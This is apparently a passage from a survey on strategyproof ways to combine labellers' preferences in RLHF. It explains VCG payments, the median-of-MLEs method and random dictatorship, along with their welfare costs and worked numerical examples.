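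Sun and colleagues adapt VCG to fine-tuning by including the penalty for moving away from the original model. Honest groups then never lose by taking part, and no group can gain by misreporting its rewards or its size. If the developer's copy of each reward model is off by at most ε for any response, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by misreporting its rewards.

To calculate each group's payment, the developer needs to know which model it would have trained without that group, and this takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training, which takes almost no extra computation but doesn't strictly guarantee honesty. It can also train briefly without each group, which preserves the guarantee but may make some payments negative. A different formula is unlikely to avoid the extra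 computation, because they prove that, with a KL penalty, any two payment rules that guarantee honesty differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

The researchers tested the payments on Llama-2 7B in two tasks. In one, one group valued harmlessness and the other valued humour. The second task was on summaries. A group could overstate its size, or it could exaggerate its rewards and subtract part of the other group's from them. Both strategies gave the group a model it liked better, but the payments made honesty the best choice in every case. The researchers generated the false reports themselves and picked the best of a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

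Park and colleagues propose similar charges for labellers who report a probability for each answer. In their example, one labeller favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and all the others favour the second by 80% to 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer and rescales these to add up to 100%, so honest reports give the first answer 33%. If the lone labeller claims 87% instead of 60%, the first answer gets the 60% she wanted, no matter how many people disagree with her.

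Charging labellers for their opinions would be a big change, since they are normally paid. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most existing RLHF doesn't do this, and suggest that a government could charge labellers through taxes or a company could do so by adjusting their pay. Charging fits Sun and colleagues' setting better, because organisations that commission a model together have to split the cost anyway.

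Payments can also be unfair, because they measure strength of preference by willingness to pay, which makes a rich group appear to care more than a poor one. In the imagined chatbot for college applicants, high-income families could outbid the students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. VCG also requires an objective that is a sum over groups, so it doesn't carry over to max-min or the Nash product, as Sun and colleagues note.

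### The median of the labellers' rewards

Without payments, guaranteeing honesty can greatly reduce welfare. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must essentially either follow one fixed voter or choose only between two fixed options. Suppose each of ten people has a favourite response worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to all ten. Following any one person gives an average of 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the compromise.

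Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, gets around this limit by assuming more and promising slightly less. MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the usual way of fitting a reward model. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate how much each labeller cares about each feature of a response, such as length or humour, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median across labellers.
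3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

Suppose five labellers give humour weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the mean and the median are 1. If the last labeller claims 30 instead of 3, the mean rises to 6.4 but the median stays at 1. She could move the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would make the policy less humorous.

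This argument treats each feature as a separate vote, which requires the strong assumption that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If more humour always meant less detail, a labeller might gain by misreporting how much she cares about detail. The A/B/C example doesn't satisfy this assumption because mixtures of three responses can't vary two features independently.

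Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the most that anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons roughly halves the maximum gain. The bound also depends on how well each labeller's comparisons cover what any policy might do, because a lie could push the policy almost anywhere. Ordinary guarantees require good coverage only of the best policy.

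The welfare loss has two parts, roughly proportional to √(d/k) and k · √(d/n), where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each provides. More labellers reduce the first part but increase the second. Going from 100 labellers to 400 halves the first, but each labeller must provide 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. With PRISM's 1,500 people and about 46 ratings each, k/√n is about 220, so the bound would probably be too large to guarantee anything.

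The first part shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as the number of labellers grows, which the proof assumes. This is reasonable when preferences spread evenly around the average. It fails in the earlier example, where 70% of people value a response 1 point above the alternative and 30% value it 10 points below. The median is +1 and the mean is −2.3, and adding labellers does not close the gap. Using the median prevents a few people from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care, but for the same reason it gives no extra weight to a minority that really does care that much.

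### Voting query by query

Wojtowicz and colleagues look for strategyproof rules in their model of choices between two responses. They show that every such rule amounts to offering each person a menu of possible model behaviours and giving her the one she likes best. Her menu depends only on what the others report. Listing all the menus that work for everyone at once is a long-standing open problem, so they study a simpler family.

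In this family, people in effect vote on each query separately, and the developer uses only which response each person prefers, not how strongly. The developer can use any voting rule in which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and a unanimous vote always decides the result. A person's utility is a sum over queries, and on each query an honest vote can only help the response she prefers, so she can't gain by lying.

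Majority vote belongs to this family, and so does random dictatorship, which picks a person at random for each query and gives the response that person prefers. A person's report matters only if she is picked, and then reporting honestly gets her the response she prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model, rather than one for each person, can give everyone the same expected utility as random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as desired. This works because the model's random responses can have the same impact, which is the vector that determines everyone's utility.

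Random dictatorship also works with more than two responses. In the A/B/C example it produces the strictly proportional policy described earlier, choosing A 80% of the time and C 20%. It never chooses B, because B is nobody's favourite, even if the groups are equally large and both would be better off with B.

### Pooled RLHF as sampling a labeller

Pooled RLHF has the same average effect as copying a random labeller's choice on each query. The slope of the training loss is zero at the best fit, so the responses the model picks have, on average, the same features as the responses the labellers picked. Utilities in this framework are weighted sums of features, so both procedures give each person the same expected utility. This holds only if the training queries match the ones people later ask.

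If labels are noiseless, every labeller always picks the response she prefers. If each labeller's share of the labels is also the same on every query, pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship and is therefore strategyproof. Pooled RLHF is not strategyproof when labels are noisy. An honest labeller with a 1-point preference then picks her preferred response 73% of the time, and she can push the model further her way by picking it 90% or 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that she has no optimal misreport, because exaggerating more always helps her.

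If all labellers exaggerate as much as they can, their labels become noiseless and the result is again a random dictatorship. This kind of exaggeration can therefore do only limited damage to pooled RLHF. It removes the information about strength of preference, which pooled labels carry only because choices are noisy.

This gives a developer only limited reassurance, for two reasons. The equivalence applies to a model that gives each response as often as the fitted scores imply, but training with a small β makes the model almost always give the response that a modest majority prefers. And if a model must pick one of three or more responses, labellers can gain by lying even when labels are noiseless. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. B wins an average of 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the pooled model ranks B first. If the 60% falsely pick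 C over B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already pointed out that the similarity to a Borda count can give labellers a reason to misreport.

### The cost of ignoring strength

Any rule that gives more influence to people who care more gives everyone a reason to claim that they care more. Voting query by query removes this reason because it ignores how strongly people care, but that means a majority's weak preference can override a small group's strong one. In the 70/30 example, majority vote always picks the response with the lower average utility and random dictatorship picks it 70% of the time, so both do worse than a coin toss.

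Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of random dictatorship is unbounded, meaning that its average utility can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable. This holds whatever each person's chance of being picked. They report that the pattern behind this worst case did not arise in their four datasets, but the rule still lost a substantial amount of average utility. The table shows how much of the best achievable average utility was lost when everyone had the same chance of being picked. The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, so 0.60 corresponds to a split of 80 to 20.

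| Dataset | Utility lost | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided, which is also where the choice of rule matters most. But when choices were precise, random dictatorship spread utility more evenly between people than pooled RLHF or the policy with the highest average utility.

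These figures may understate the danger to a minority with intense preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how strong a preference was from how consistently people chose, and consistency hardly changes once a preference is clear.

### Do real labellers misreport?

The concern that labellers will misreport to gain influence rests mostly on theory and simulation. Sun and colleagues simulated the lies in their experiments, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treated people's recorded choices as honest. Park and colleagues give the example of users of online rating systems who give extreme scores to pull the average towards their own view, but they offer no data.

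The incentive to misreport is probably weak for a typical paid labeller, who is one of many and may not know how the developer will use the labels. It is stronger for a government, company or campaign that supplies a whole group's rewards, as in federated training, and for organised users whose feedback is used directly to train the next model. If the developer publishes the welfare function and the weights, people can check whether the rule is fair, but they can also work out how to misreport effectively.

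A developer could measure exaggeration by telling a randomly chosen half of a group's labellers how it will combine the groups' rewards. If those labellers chose more consistently than the rest on contested prompts but not on neutral ones, the difference would be evidence of exaggeration and would show roughly how large it is.
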